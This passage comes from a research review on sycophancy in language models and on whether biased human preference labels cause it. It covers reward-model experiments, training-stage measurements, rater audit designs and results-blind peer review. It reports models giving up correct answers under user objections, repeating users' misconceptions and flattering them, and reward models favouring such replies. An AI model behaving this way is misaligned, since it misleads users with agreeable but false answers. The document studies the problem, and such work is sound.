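The researchers divided the prompts by the direction of the tilt and tried *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes $N$ responses and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. As $N$ grew, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on prompts that tilted toward agreement and less often on the others. This result partly follows from the method, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the tilt and select the responses. But they measured the tilt on responses written under specific instructions, and it still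 predicted the direction of change when a different model wrote responses without those instructions. A language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before, although this comparison covered only one pair of models.

None of this directly measures the labels, because no human raters compared the responses to these prompts. The smallest reward model had about 0.4 billion parameters and may not have encoded the fact that muscle doesn't turn into fat. It could then have tended to score agreeing responses higher even if the raters behind its training data had always preferred the truth. The agreeing responses may also have sounded more encouraging, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Not every prompt contained a mistake, either; one asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

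Sharma and colleagues had earlier tested the preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, with mixed results. They tracked three kinds of sycophancy:

- **Answer sycophancy** is giving a different answer to a factual question because the user suggested one.
- **Mimicry sycophancy** is repeating the user's mistake, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet.
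- **Feedback sycophancy** is praising an argument more because the user likes it.

Selecting the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier Claude model reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy, but mimicry and feedback sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The covariance in Shapira and colleagues' formula depends on the starting model and the prompts, and both differed between the two procedures, so mimicry could fall in one and rise in the other.

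Even where sycophancy fell, the preference model could have reduced it further. The researchers also added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the preference model scored it. The responses selected this way were consistently less sycophantic than those selected with the ordinary scores.

They also had the preference model score responses to their 266 misconceptions. It scored the sycophantic response higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. The sycophantic responses were polished arguments and the bare corrections gave no reasons, which probably explains this result more than agreement does. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic responses, but for the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

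In the harshest test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 responses to each misconception, and the preference model selected one. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected responses were still sycophantic. A judge that always chose a truthful response when there was one would have reduced this to about 25%. The 50-point difference is due to the preference model, but it can't all be attributed to human raters, because Anthropic had trained the preference model on both human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness, and the experiment didn't separate their effects.

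### A penalty for agreeing with a mistake

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the labels alone. During training, developers would subtract an amount $\lambda$ from the score of any response that agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep the model from agreeing more often than it did at the start:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

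Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing responses, and $m_0$ is its average over corrections. In the 60% example, $m_1/m_0$ is $1.5^\beta$, so the penalty is 0.405 at any strength. This cancels the reward gap, and the model still agrees 30% of the time. If corrections already have the larger average weight, the penalty is zero.

The researchers prove that, among all models that agree no more often than the starting model, the penalty produces the one whose responses are statistically closest to those of a model with ordinary training. It should therefore preserve most of what else the model learned from the labels. A separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so they suggest a single one for all prompts with a false belief. That would hold agreement steady on average, but the model could still become more sycophantic on some prompts if it became less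 so on others.

They cite an earlier experiment on the penalty and did not test it themselves. In that experiment, Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The hard part is building a detector that recognizes implied agreement, since a model in training may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Developers also need to know which users are wrong, or they will penalize the model for agreeing with users who are right.

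Even a perfect detector would miss self-agreement when both responses contradict the user, as the stress and bacteria answers about ulcers do. Neither response would be penalized, so the reward would still reflect the rater's misconception.

### Models that were sycophantic before preference training

The penalty also can't make a model less sycophantic than it was when preference training began, and Yang and colleagues found that models may already be very sycophantic by then. They studied three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. The base version has learned only to continue text, and in instruction tuning, developers train it to imitate example responses. After preference training, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also went through reinforcement learning, with a program checking their answers.

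The researchers gave every version three tests. The first measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer to a math or medical question when the user objected. The second measured how often it sided with the user's opinions on politics, philosophy and language research. The third was Cheng and colleagues' test of whether a model protects the user's self-image. The scores are percentages, and a higher score means more sycophancy.

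| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Siding with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
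| Protecting self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the model's score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. It lowered the score in four others, and the average change over all nine was about 0.3 points. OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion test, nearly 12 points, came after preference training, in the stage that rewarded checkable answers.

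The 92% figure makes the effect of preference training look slightly smaller than it was. On the opinion test, a model whose answers didn't depend on the user's views would agree with the user about half the time, so the neutral score is 50. Measured from 50, Tülu 3 had about 83% as much lean toward the user's views before preference training as it had afterward.

This is strong evidence that these models' sycophancy doesn't come mainly from their own preference training, but it doesn't rule out an effect from preference labels. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example responses used in instruction tuning. A small model that imitates those responses could pick up a bias from labels its own developers never saw. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't trace this. They also found that, in all three families, the preferred responses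 scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy, so the preference data apparently did push the models slightly toward sycophancy.

We can learn even less about human raters from the study, because AI models made most of the judgments. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT models judged the pairs for Tülu 3 and about half of those for OLMo 3. For most of OLMo 3's other pairs, the developers had a large model write one response and a very small model write the other, and automatically labeled the large model's response as preferred, so nobody judged the responses.

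AI judges can be biased too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI-graded rubrics that emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the rubrics de-emphasized them, although the researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect.

### A rise in sycophancy without biased labels

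Blank and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 and found a much larger effect of preference training. They asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, and followed each answer with one of 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" The share of correct answers that OLMo 3 abandoned rose from 12% before preference training to 32% after it. Yang and colleagues had measured a rise of only 3.3 points in the same tendency. Their objections escalated to arguments and citations, and the model already abandoned its answer 60.5% of the time before preference training, so a greater sensitivity to mild pressure may have been harder to detect. Both groups found that Tülu 3 became slightly less likely to abandon correct answers.

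The increase in OLMo 3 looks like what Shapira and colleagues' theory predicts for biased labels, so Blank and colleagues checked the labels. An AI grader found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one of the two responses endorsed a user's false premise, that response was preferred 10.6% of the time. If that were the probability in every mixed pair, $B$ would be about −2.1, a strong preference for correction.

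The researchers traced the increase to the models that had written the responses. The large model, Qwen3-32B, abandoned correct answers 22.5 times as often as the small one, Qwen3-0.6B. Preference training makes a model more like the writer of the preferred responses and less like the writer of the rejected ones. This evidently extended to how the model reacted to objections, even though hardly any training conversations contained one. After training only on pairs from these two models, the rate of abandoning correct answers was 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses counted as preferred, the rate was 0.6%.

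The effect was spread so thinly across the data that removing up to 60,000 of the pairs most associated with it did not reduce sycophancy. Fifteen models trained on responses from different pairs of writers showed the same pattern. The more sycophantic the preferred writer was relative to the rejected one, the more sycophantic the trained model tended to be.

A rise in sycophancy after preference training therefore doesn't show that raters favored agreement. Shapira and colleagues' theorems still hold when the reward reflects preferences on the prompt in question, but they don't cover habits that a model picks up from unrelated prompts, which seem to have mattered more for OLMo 3. Human raters with no bias toward agreement could set off the same process if they preferred a stronger model's responses for their quality and that model also gave in more easily.

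### The same average, but different mistakes

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that the average rate at which a model gives in to users can stay stable while the questions on which it gives in change greatly. They tested 741 versions of 30 open models, from early pretraining to release. Each version read a short account of something a person had done and a verdict, written by the researchers, on whether it was wrong. A user then disagreed with the verdict or questioned it. Most models already gave in to this pressure before instruction tuning, and later training moved the average up or down. This broadly supports Yang and colleagues.

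The pattern of which questions make the model give in to pressure mostly formed later. Huang and Cai tried to predict this pattern for the released Tülu 3 model, after accounting for its answers without pressure. Using the version from just after preference training as a predictor removed 85% of the remaining error. Using a model trained differently from the same base removed only 19%.

Some of that advantage comes from timing, because the version after preference training is also the closest to release. In one version of OLMo 3, instruction tuning alone had already established most of the pattern. Huang and Cai also didn't examine the labels, so they can't attribute the pattern to raters' beliefs.

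Still, their result is relevant to how a belief shared by raters would affect a model. Raters who believe stress causes ulcers would push the model toward that false answer, and other misconceptions would push it toward other false answers. The model's average rate of agreeing with users might not change. To detect such an effect, researchers would need to compare the model's errors with the raters' beliefs, which none of these studies recorded.

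## How to measure the bias in labels

A developer can't tell from an ordinary preference dataset what the raters believe, but can repeat the reviewer experiments with them if they are still reachable. The developer would ask raters who believe a claim and raters who reject it to compare the same two responses, one supporting the claim and one opposing it, and check whether the two groups choose differently.

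The data from Stray and colleagues come close to this. People on the more conservative side of an issue gave an average approval of 0.74 to the response arguing their side and 0.47 to the response arguing the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. People on the more liberal side gave 0.75 and 0.48. Each side favored its own response by 0.27, so the agreement effect is slightly more than one step on the five-point scale that participants used. But these are approval ratings, and the two responses differed in their arguments as well as their conclusions. To measure the bias in preference labels, an auditor needs choices between responses that differ in little except the conclusion.

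### Setting up the audit

Suppose the claim is that homework helps young children learn math. About a week before the labeling, the auditor asks the raters how likely they think the claim is to be true, along with a few dozen unrelated questions so that homework doesn't stand out. The auditor has to ask about the claim itself instead of guessing raters' beliefs from their politics. Stray and colleagues found that people's positions on some issues, such as labor unions and the death penalty, were almost unrelated to the main liberal-conservative divide. Guessing would put many raters in the wrong group and make the effect look smaller than it is.

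The timing of the question also matters. Raters who have just stated an opinion may judge the responses differently because of it. If the auditor asks afterward, a persuasive response may already have changed the rater's mind, and the belief will seem to explain a choice that came before it. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023) works out how far each problem could distort a result and analyzes a third design, which randomizes whether people answer before or after. An auditor could ask most raters well in advance and a random few afterward, then check whether the two groups give similar results.

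The pairs are harder to write for raters than they were for referees. Mahoney could swap the labels on a graph because each referee saw only one version. A rater sees both responses together and would notice if they described the same study with opposite results. The auditor can avoid this by inventing two studies, as Lord and colleagues did for the death penalty. In one, researchers randomly assign 40 classes to get homework or none. In the other, they follow 40 schools that changed their homework policy. Each description comes in two versions that differ only in whether the children with homework gained six points more or six points less than the others.

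Half the raters on each side of the homework question see the random-assignment study supporting homework and the policy study opposing it, and the other half see the reverse. If raters prefer random assignment, that preference will help the response that supports homework in one half and hurt it in the other. The auditor also randomizes which response appears on the left, and varies the prompt so that the user believes in homework, doubts it, or states no view.

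Another group compares the same two descriptions with the results deleted. Believers and disbelievers in this group should make similar choices. If they don't, they differ in their taste for methods or writing styles, and the auditor can't attribute the whole difference in the main comparison to the conclusions. Because this group sees no conclusions, its choices also provide a measure of which description is better.

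The raters should answer the question they normally answer when labeling, because the wording can change the result. Stray and colleagues found that people approved of balanced responses somewhat less than responses that took their own side, but rated the two almost equally fair, with an average difference of at most 2%. An audit that asked about fairness could miss a bias that affects preferences. Because the studies are invented, the auditor also has to tell the raters so afterward and keep the audit's labels out of the training data.

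### From choices to coefficients

Let A be the response that supports the claim, wherever it appears on the screen, and B the one that opposes it. A logistic regression can then split the log-odds of choosing A into separate parts:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = q \cdot \text{quality} + u \cdot \text{user match} + r \cdot \text{rater match} + \text{item} + \text{rater}$$

*Quality* is 1 if A describes the better study and −1 if B does, going by the version without results. *User match* is 1 if the user supports the claim, −1 if the user opposes it, and 0 if the user states no view. *Rater match* is coded the same way for the rater's own belief. The coefficients $q$, $u$ and $r$ measure how strongly the choice is affected by study quality, agreement with the user, and agreement with the rater's own belief, respectively.

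The item term covers anything that draws all raters toward the supporting response on a particular issue, regardless of their beliefs, such as the claim being true or more plausible. The rater term accounts for people who tend to choose supporting responses on every issue. Most raters will be believers on some issues and disbelievers on others, so the auditor can compare the same person's choices in both roles.

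Suppose believers choose the supporting response 62% of the time and disbelievers choose it 44% of the time. If the auditor has balanced quality and the user's view across both groups, those terms roughly cancel, leaving two equations:

$$\text{item} + r = \ln\frac{0.62}{0.38} \approx 0.49 \qquad\qquad \text{item} - r = \ln\frac{0.44}{0.56} \approx -0.24$$

Half the difference gives a rater-belief coefficient, $r$, of about 0.37. The average gives a shared preference for the supporting response of about 0.12. Without a shared preference, raters would choose the response that matched their belief 59% of the time. A rater with no opinion would choose the supporting response 53% of the time. The pooled labels of equal numbers of believers and disbelievers would favor it at the same rate, so a developer who looked only at the total would see almost no sign of the raters' bias.

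To see how the user's view fits in, suppose $u$ is 0.2. The model then predicts how often each group chooses the supporting response:

| | User supports the claim | User opposes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rater believes the claim | 67% | 57% |
| Rater disbelieves the claim | 49% | 39% |

The rows average 62% and 44%, as before. When raters label their own prompts, the auditor sees only the 67% and the 39%. The auditor can use those figures to calculate the sum of $u$ and $r$, about 0.57, but not their separate values.

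This calculation leaves out differences among individual raters and issues. A full regression that includes them usually gives a somewhat larger $r$, because averaging over varied people and topics pulls the percentages toward 50%. The auditor should also let $r$ differ by issue, because a single coefficient could hide a strong bias on a few issues. In the data from Stray and colleagues, conservatives' approval on abortion was 26% lower for the balanced response than for a response on their own side, a far larger drop than the average across issues.

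### How many judgments the audit needs

A gap between 50% and 55% corresponds to an $r$ of only 0.10, but strong optimization can enlarge a lean of that size considerably. By convention, researchers plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of independent judgments needed in each group is then:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.55 \times 0.45\,]}{(0.55 - 0.50)^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

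The required number rises steeply as the gap gets smaller:

| Rates in the two groups | Judgments needed per group |
|---|---|
| 44% and 62% | about 120 |
| 50% and 60% | about 385 |
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% and 53% | about 4,350 |

The reviewer studies were far smaller. Mahoney's main comparison had 26 reviews, Koehler's mailed experiment had about 113 respondents, and the antibiotics trial at two orthopedic journals had 210 reviews. With 210 judgments split evenly between two groups, an auditor could reliably detect a difference between 50% and 69%, but not a much smaller one. With only 26 judgments in total, the 95% confidence interval for the $r$ of 0.37 in the example would run from about −0.4 to 1.2. Mahoney's reviewers gave ratings on a scale, which carry more information than a choice between two responses, but he would still have needed about 25 reviews of each version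 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he found.

Labelers can make 3,120 judgments in about 50 hours, at just under a minute each. The same number of journal reviews, at four hours each, would take about 12,500 hours.

An auditor can't collect all 3,120 judgments from a few people, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. If each rater judges 20 pairs and those judgments correlate at 0.05, the standard correction multiplies the requirement by $1 + 19 \times 0.05 = 1.95$. Each group then needs about 3,040 judgments, or 152 raters. The audit also needs to cover many issues, because thousands of judgments about homework would show only how people label answers about homework.

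### Planting the same error on both sides

Raters' choices alone don't show whether they looked harder for faults in the response they disliked. To test this, the auditor can plant an error that anyone could check, such as "30 of the 40 classes, or 60%", when the correct figure is 75%. The auditor gives a random half of the raters a response that agrees with them and the other half a response that disagrees, with the same erroneous sentence in both.

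Mahoney could count only the errors that his referees chose to mention. An auditor can first collect each rater's choice and written reasons, then ask the rater to mark every mistake in both responses. A rater who marks an error only when asked may have noticed it earlier and let it pass, or may have found it on a second reading. Asking a separate group to look for mistakes from the start would help distinguish these possibilities.

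The error should also be moderately hard to find. Reviewers in the antibiotics trial caught fewer than one of the five planted errors on average, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. The auditor should pilot several errors and keep those that about half the raters find.

Error-free responses are just as important, because raters may object more readily to a response they dislike without being any better at spotting its faults. Suppose raters mark 30% of planted errors in agreeing responses and 50% in disagreeing ones, but also wrongly mark 5% of sound passages in agreeing responses and 15% in disagreeing ones. Then $d'$, a standard measure of the ability to tell errors from sound passages, is 1.12 for agreeing responses and 1.04 for disagreeing ones. The raters distinguished errors about equally well in both, and marked more of them in disagreeing responses because they objected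 more readily.

Researchers can also judge the size of the belief coefficient by comparing it with the effect of a planted error. If moving the error from one response to the other changes the log-odds by twice as much as switching from a disbelieving rater to a believing one, belief matters half as much as that error. The comparison applies only to errors of similar seriousness, since a more glaring one would make belief look less important.

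### Estimates from labels that already exist

Most developers would rather analyze data they already have. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, researchers can usually see the prompts, responses and labels, and often timestamps, but they can't count on having rater IDs, let alone a record of each rater's earlier tasks.

One option is the feature regression that Sharma and colleagues used. It resembles the audit's regression, with $u$ and many measures of quality but without $r$. A rater's belief still affects the choice, so its effect ends up partly in the other coefficients. If a share $s$ of raters hold the user's view and the coefficients are small, the estimated effect of matching the user is roughly:

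$$u_{\text{estimated}} \approx u + (2s - 1)\,r$$

If $u$ is 0.2 and $r$ is 0.37, the estimate is 0.2 when half the raters share the user's view, 0.35 when 70% do, and 0.05 when 30% do. Raters with no wish to please the user would also produce an estimate of 0.2 if 70% of them shared the user's view and $r$ were 0.5. The mixed-pair statistic in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* combines the two influences in the same way.

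The features can also be hard to separate. Sharma and colleagues originally had separate features for matching beliefs the user stated and beliefs the user only implied. They couldn't estimate the two effects reliably in the regression, so they reported the combined effect. They also used a prior that pulls every coefficient toward zero, which makes a weak influence look even weaker.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues split their agreement margins by whether the user's claim was valid, a standard that doesn't depend on the raters' beliefs. A large margin on invalid claims is a clear warning. A reassuring result is harder to interpret, because raters who follow their own beliefs can also produce it. Suppose raters choose the response that matches their own view 80% of the time, 70% of them share users' valid claims, and 40% share the invalid ones. The margins would be +24 for valid claims and −12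 for invalid ones. These raters would reward accuracy on average, but only because most of their beliefs happen to be true.

The same raters would favor the error on any misconception that most of them shared, but the overall margin for invalid claims could still be negative if the dataset contains enough less popular misconceptions. Splitting invalid claims further by how many people believe them would help. Researchers could estimate how common each belief is from a separate survey, even if they can no longer reach the original raters.

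When a dataset does include rater IDs, researchers can try to infer beliefs from each person's other ratings. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) does this for Community Notes, where users of the social network X write and rate fact-checks of posts. Each rater has a score that summarizes their rating pattern, negative for left-leaning and positive for right-leaning. The researchers grouped raters by this score and used it in a regression to test whether ratings of AI-written and human-written notes differed across the political spectrum.

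Inferring people's beliefs from their preference labels could easily become circular. If researchers call someone conservative for choosing conservative responses, they will inevitably find that conservatives choose conservative responses. To avoid this, they would have to infer a person's beliefs from some of that person's labels and test for bias in the rest. A single political score is also a poor guide to beliefs about ulcers or phone batteries.

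### Tracing suspect labels with influence functions

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, look for individual labels that make a reward model worse. They start with a small set of trusted comparisons, called a validation set. For each label in the training data, they estimate how the reward model's error on the trusted set would change if that label counted slightly more:

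$$I(d) = -\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d)$$

Here $\nabla \ell(d)$ describes how label $d$ influences the model's weights, and $\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}$ describes how changes in the weights affect the error on the trusted set. The matrix $H^{-1}$ adjusts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the weights. A positive result means that the label increases the error, so the label is suspect.

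Calculating the influence of each label exactly is impractical for a large model, so Min and colleagues approximated it and compressed the data for each label from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. Processing 100,000 comparisons took 11.1 hours, and calculating the influence of all of them then took 92 seconds.

To test the method, they took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and flipped 4.17% of the labels, about 625, so that the more sycophantic response was marked as preferred. Their trusted set had 171 comparisons in which the less sycophantic response was preferred. The method scored a flipped label as more suspect than an unflipped one 71.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The other scoring methods they tried reached at most 58.5%. When they flipped labels to favor longer responses, the method reached 80.0%, probably because length is much easier to recognize than undeserved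 agreement.

With a score of 71.1%, the method still produces many false alarms. When the threshold was set to catch 80% of the flipped labels, it also flagged 51% of the others. Only about 500 of the roughly 7,850 flagged labels had been flipped, or 6%, which is only slightly above the 4% in the data as a whole. (Some of the unflipped labels may already have been biased, so some of those flags may be correct.) The method is more useful for choosing a short list to check by hand.

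Min and colleagues made such a list from the original, unflipped data. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, reviewed the 100 most suspect labels and 100 random ones without knowing which response the original rater had preferred. They judged 55 of the suspect labels and 33 of the random ones wrong. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but because the reviewers rejected a third of the random labels too, much of what they called mislabeling may be normal disagreement.

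The results depend heavily on the trusted set. In the length test, a trusted set from a different dataset lowered the score from 80.0% to 62.0%. A trusted set in which the longer response always won lowered it to 20.2%, so the method mostly flagged labels it should not have. If the people who assemble a trusted set share a misconception with the raters, the method will tend to flag the raters who answered correctly.

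With a carefully checked trusted set, researchers could find labels that favor a known misconception, but they couldn't tell whether a rater shared it or was only being kind to the user. The formula gives the label the same score either way.

### Why agreement between raters is not a check

Developers routinely measure how often raters agree, but high agreement doesn't show that the labels are sound, because raters can share a bias. Suppose all the raters hold the same belief and choose the response that matches it 95% of the time. Two of them will agree on 90.5% of pairs ($0.95^2 + 0.05^2$). If the matching response is equally likely to appear on either side of the screen, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.81, which most researchers would consider excellent.

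Now suppose half the raters hold the opposite belief and follow it just as strongly. Two raters from the same side still agree 90.5% of the time, but two from opposite sides agree only 9.5% of the time. Across all pairs of raters, the average is 50%, and kappa is zero. Each rater is as biased as before, and the agreement score changed only because the raters no longer share a belief.

Recruiting raters with more varied views could make a dataset look less reliable while making a shared misconception less likely to dominate it. Filtering for agreement has the opposite effect. If four of five raters share a belief and the developer keeps only the three closest scores, as HelpSteer3 did, the developer will probably discard the dissenting score.

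Testing a reward model on labels set aside from training doesn't solve the problem either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that if the test labels come from the same affected raters, they contain the same bias. A reward model that has learned the raters' misconception will predict those labels better than one that has learned the truth.

### Using known answers to tell bias from reasonable doubt

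A positive $r$ may not be a fault, even in a well-run crossed audit, because a rater with good reasons for a belief should be more suspicious of a response that contradicts it. Auditors can use questions with known answers to check whether this suspicion improves the labels.

Suppose raters choose the correct response 85% of the time when it matches their belief and 45% of the time when it contradicts it, while raters with no opinion choose correctly 68% of the time. If 70% of the beliefs are true, the raters with opinions will be right 73% of the time ($0.7 \times 0.85 + 0.3 \times 0.45$), so relying on their beliefs makes them more accurate. If only half are true, they will be right 65% of the time and would do better without an opinion. Relying on beliefs improves accuracy only when more than about 58% of them are true. Raters with no opinion may also know less about the subject, so the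 auditor should compare the two groups on questions where neither has a view.

The average can still hide errors on particular topics, so the auditor should report accuracy separately for true and false beliefs, and for each common misconception.

If the auditor recorded how sure raters were, the auditor can also use claims with known answers to check whether they were too sure. About 90% of the claims that raters call 90% likely should be true. If only 60% are, the raters should have been only mildly suspicious of contrary evidence, like someone who is 60% sure, even if they reasoned perfectly from the confidence they had.

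The cleanest test uses tasks whose correct answer doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. The auditor gives raters a short study and two summaries of it, one faithful and one that misreports the result, and asks which is more faithful. Raters can answer by comparing the summaries with the study, so doubts about the study are no reason to prefer the wrong summary. If raters choose the faithful one 90% of the time when they like the study's result and 78% when they don't, reasonable caution about the claim can't explain the 12-point difference. The test also works for unsettled questions, because the auditor only needs to know what the study reported.

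## Safeguards that hide the conclusion or the user's view

If an audit shows that raters favor conclusions they already believe, a developer could hide the conclusion from them while they judge the rest of the answer. A few journals have tried this with referees since the 1970s, and developers could adapt the journals' methods.

### Accepting a study before it has results

*Results-blind review* can take place before a study has any results. An early version came from parapsychology, where Martin Johnson, a professor at the University of Utrecht, proposed in 1974 that researchers write most of a paper before running the experiment. They would set out the hypotheses and procedure, leave the tables empty, and start the experiment only when an editor had promised to publish the study whatever the results. Johnson and a colleague then founded the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which adopted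 this policy in 1976 but also published ordinary papers.

Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, compared papers that the journal's editors had accepted in advance with its other papers, over the 17 years in which it published both. Statistically significant results supported 11 of 131 hypotheses (8.4%) in the papers accepted in advance and 66 of 232 (28.4%) in the others. If ESP doesn't exist, about 5% of honest tests should still come out significant by chance. The 8.4% rate is compatible with that (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 16.8%), but the 28.4% rate is not. Nobody seems to have kept the original plans, so we can't check how closely the researchers followed them.

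The journal *Cortex* introduced the modern form, the *registered report*, in 2013. More than 300 journals have since adopted it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) describe two stages of review. Authors first submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, and reviewers can ask for changes before the study is run. If the plan satisfies the reviewers, the journal commits to publishing the paper whether or not the data support the hypotheses. After the study, reviewers check that the authors kept to the plan and interpreted the results fairly.

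Some journals have also offered results-free review, in which authors finish the study but remove the results from the manuscript. This suits more research, but *The perceived feasibility of methods to reduce publication bias* raises the objection that authors know what they found and may write the introduction to fit it. One academic surveyed for that study also worried that journals would accept only safe bets if they had to commit before seeing the results.

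Neither format hides the hypothesis, so a behaviorist reviewing a plan to test whether prizes reduce children's interest in puzzles could still think the question is foolish.

### Why registered reports contain fewer positive results

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results were positive in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

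The registered reports and ordinary papers that Scheel and colleagues compared may have differed in topic or journal. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, therefore matched each of 170 registered reports to two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible. She counted every hypothesis she could find, not only the first. On average, 46% of the hypotheses in a registered report had at least partial support, compared with 78% in an ordinary paper. That gap is smaller than the one Scheel and colleagues found, but still large.

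Biased referees can't explain most of the difference between 44% and 96%. If psychologists' hypotheses really succeed 44% of the time, selective publication alone would have to make positive studies about 30 times as likely to be published as negative ones to raise that rate to 96%. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* estimated that positive results multiplied a submitted manuscript's odds of publication by only 1.30. Even if that made positive studies 1.3 times as likely to be published, the rate would rise only to about 51%. Most of the difference probably comes from authors, who may not submit failed studies, may try several analyses until one gives a positive result, or may save the registered format for hypotheses they are less sure of.

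In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) examined a University of Edinburgh registry where parapsychologists file their plans before an experiment. Administrators review each plan and post it permanently, but they don't promise publication. The data supported 16 of 100 hypotheses in the registered studies, compared with 95 of 204 (46.6%) in unregistered papers from the same journals. Some failures may be missing, since only 38 of the 53 eligible studies had posted results. The registered studies had a much lower success rate even though no journal hid the results from its referees.

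Filing a plan may not be enough if nobody reviews it. Wiseman and Watt cite a comparison in mainstream psychology in which about 68% of results were positive whether or not the researchers had filed a plan. Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, also judge the evidence much clearer for registered reports than for registration alone.

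Registered reports also seem to be good studies. In the nonprofit Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers. They judged the question and the proposed method before reading the results, then rated the analysis and the paper as a whole. Registered reports averaged higher on all 19 criteria, though the difference in novelty was slight and could have been due to chance.

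In all these comparisons, researchers chose whether to register, so the groups may have differed from the start. Randomized experiments would avoid this problem, but *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, a broad review of such reforms, found only 5 among 105 studies. A review of registered reports in psychology, *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), calls the evidence limited. The Center for Open Science is inviting journals to run randomized trials of a related policy for *The Registered Revisions Project*, which may provide better evidence.

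These comparisons didn't record what the reviewers believed, which is a bigger problem for studying the effect of belief. Their counts of positive results are relevant to positive-outcome bias, but they can't show whether reviewers favored conclusions they agreed with.

### Two journals that withheld results

The political science journal *Comparative Political Studies* published a special issue of papers that referees had judged without seeing results. Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016), who edited the issue, report in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* that they received 19 submissions. One author withdrew, the editors rejected eight papers themselves, and referees reviewed the other ten. The journal accepted three. The editors also made their decisions before seeing the results.

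Reviewers declined slightly less often than usual, at 37% compared with the journal's normal 47%. The journal's regular editors thought the reviews were better than average. The reviewers mostly wrote about the theory and whether the question mattered, although Findley and colleagues had feared they would fuss over technique.

Referees and authors found it very hard to agree on what a null result would mean, because it could count against the theory or just reflect a weak test. Referees still thought about possible results even though they didn't know the actual ones. Almost all the submissions were experiments or statistical comparisons across many cases. Findley and colleagues take the lack of qualitative work as a sign that the format has limits, which makes sense, because a historian's method and findings are hard to separate. They also had no ordinary reviews of the same papers for comparison.

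*BMC Psychology* began a pilot of results-free review in 2016 to find out whether a randomized trial would be practical. Button, Clark and colleagues reported early figures in *Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Results-Blind Peer Review*. Authors agreed to take part with 14 of the first 50 articles. Six of those papers had reached a first decision, in 46 days on average compared with 82 for the journal's standard submissions, but six volunteered papers are far too few to show that the method is faster. The journal closed the pilot in 2020 and went back to showing reviewers the results.

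Mahoney did assign referees to his no-results version at random, but there were only 14 of them.

### Hiding the author's name

Journals hide who wrote a paper much more often than they hide its conclusion, and this safeguard has been tested in better trials. In *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), researchers sent each of 127 manuscripts to two reviewers, one of whom was randomly chosen to receive a copy without the authors' names or institutions. The blinding worked for only 73% of reviewers. Even so, the reviews of the anonymous copies were better, averaging 3.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1 for the other reviews.

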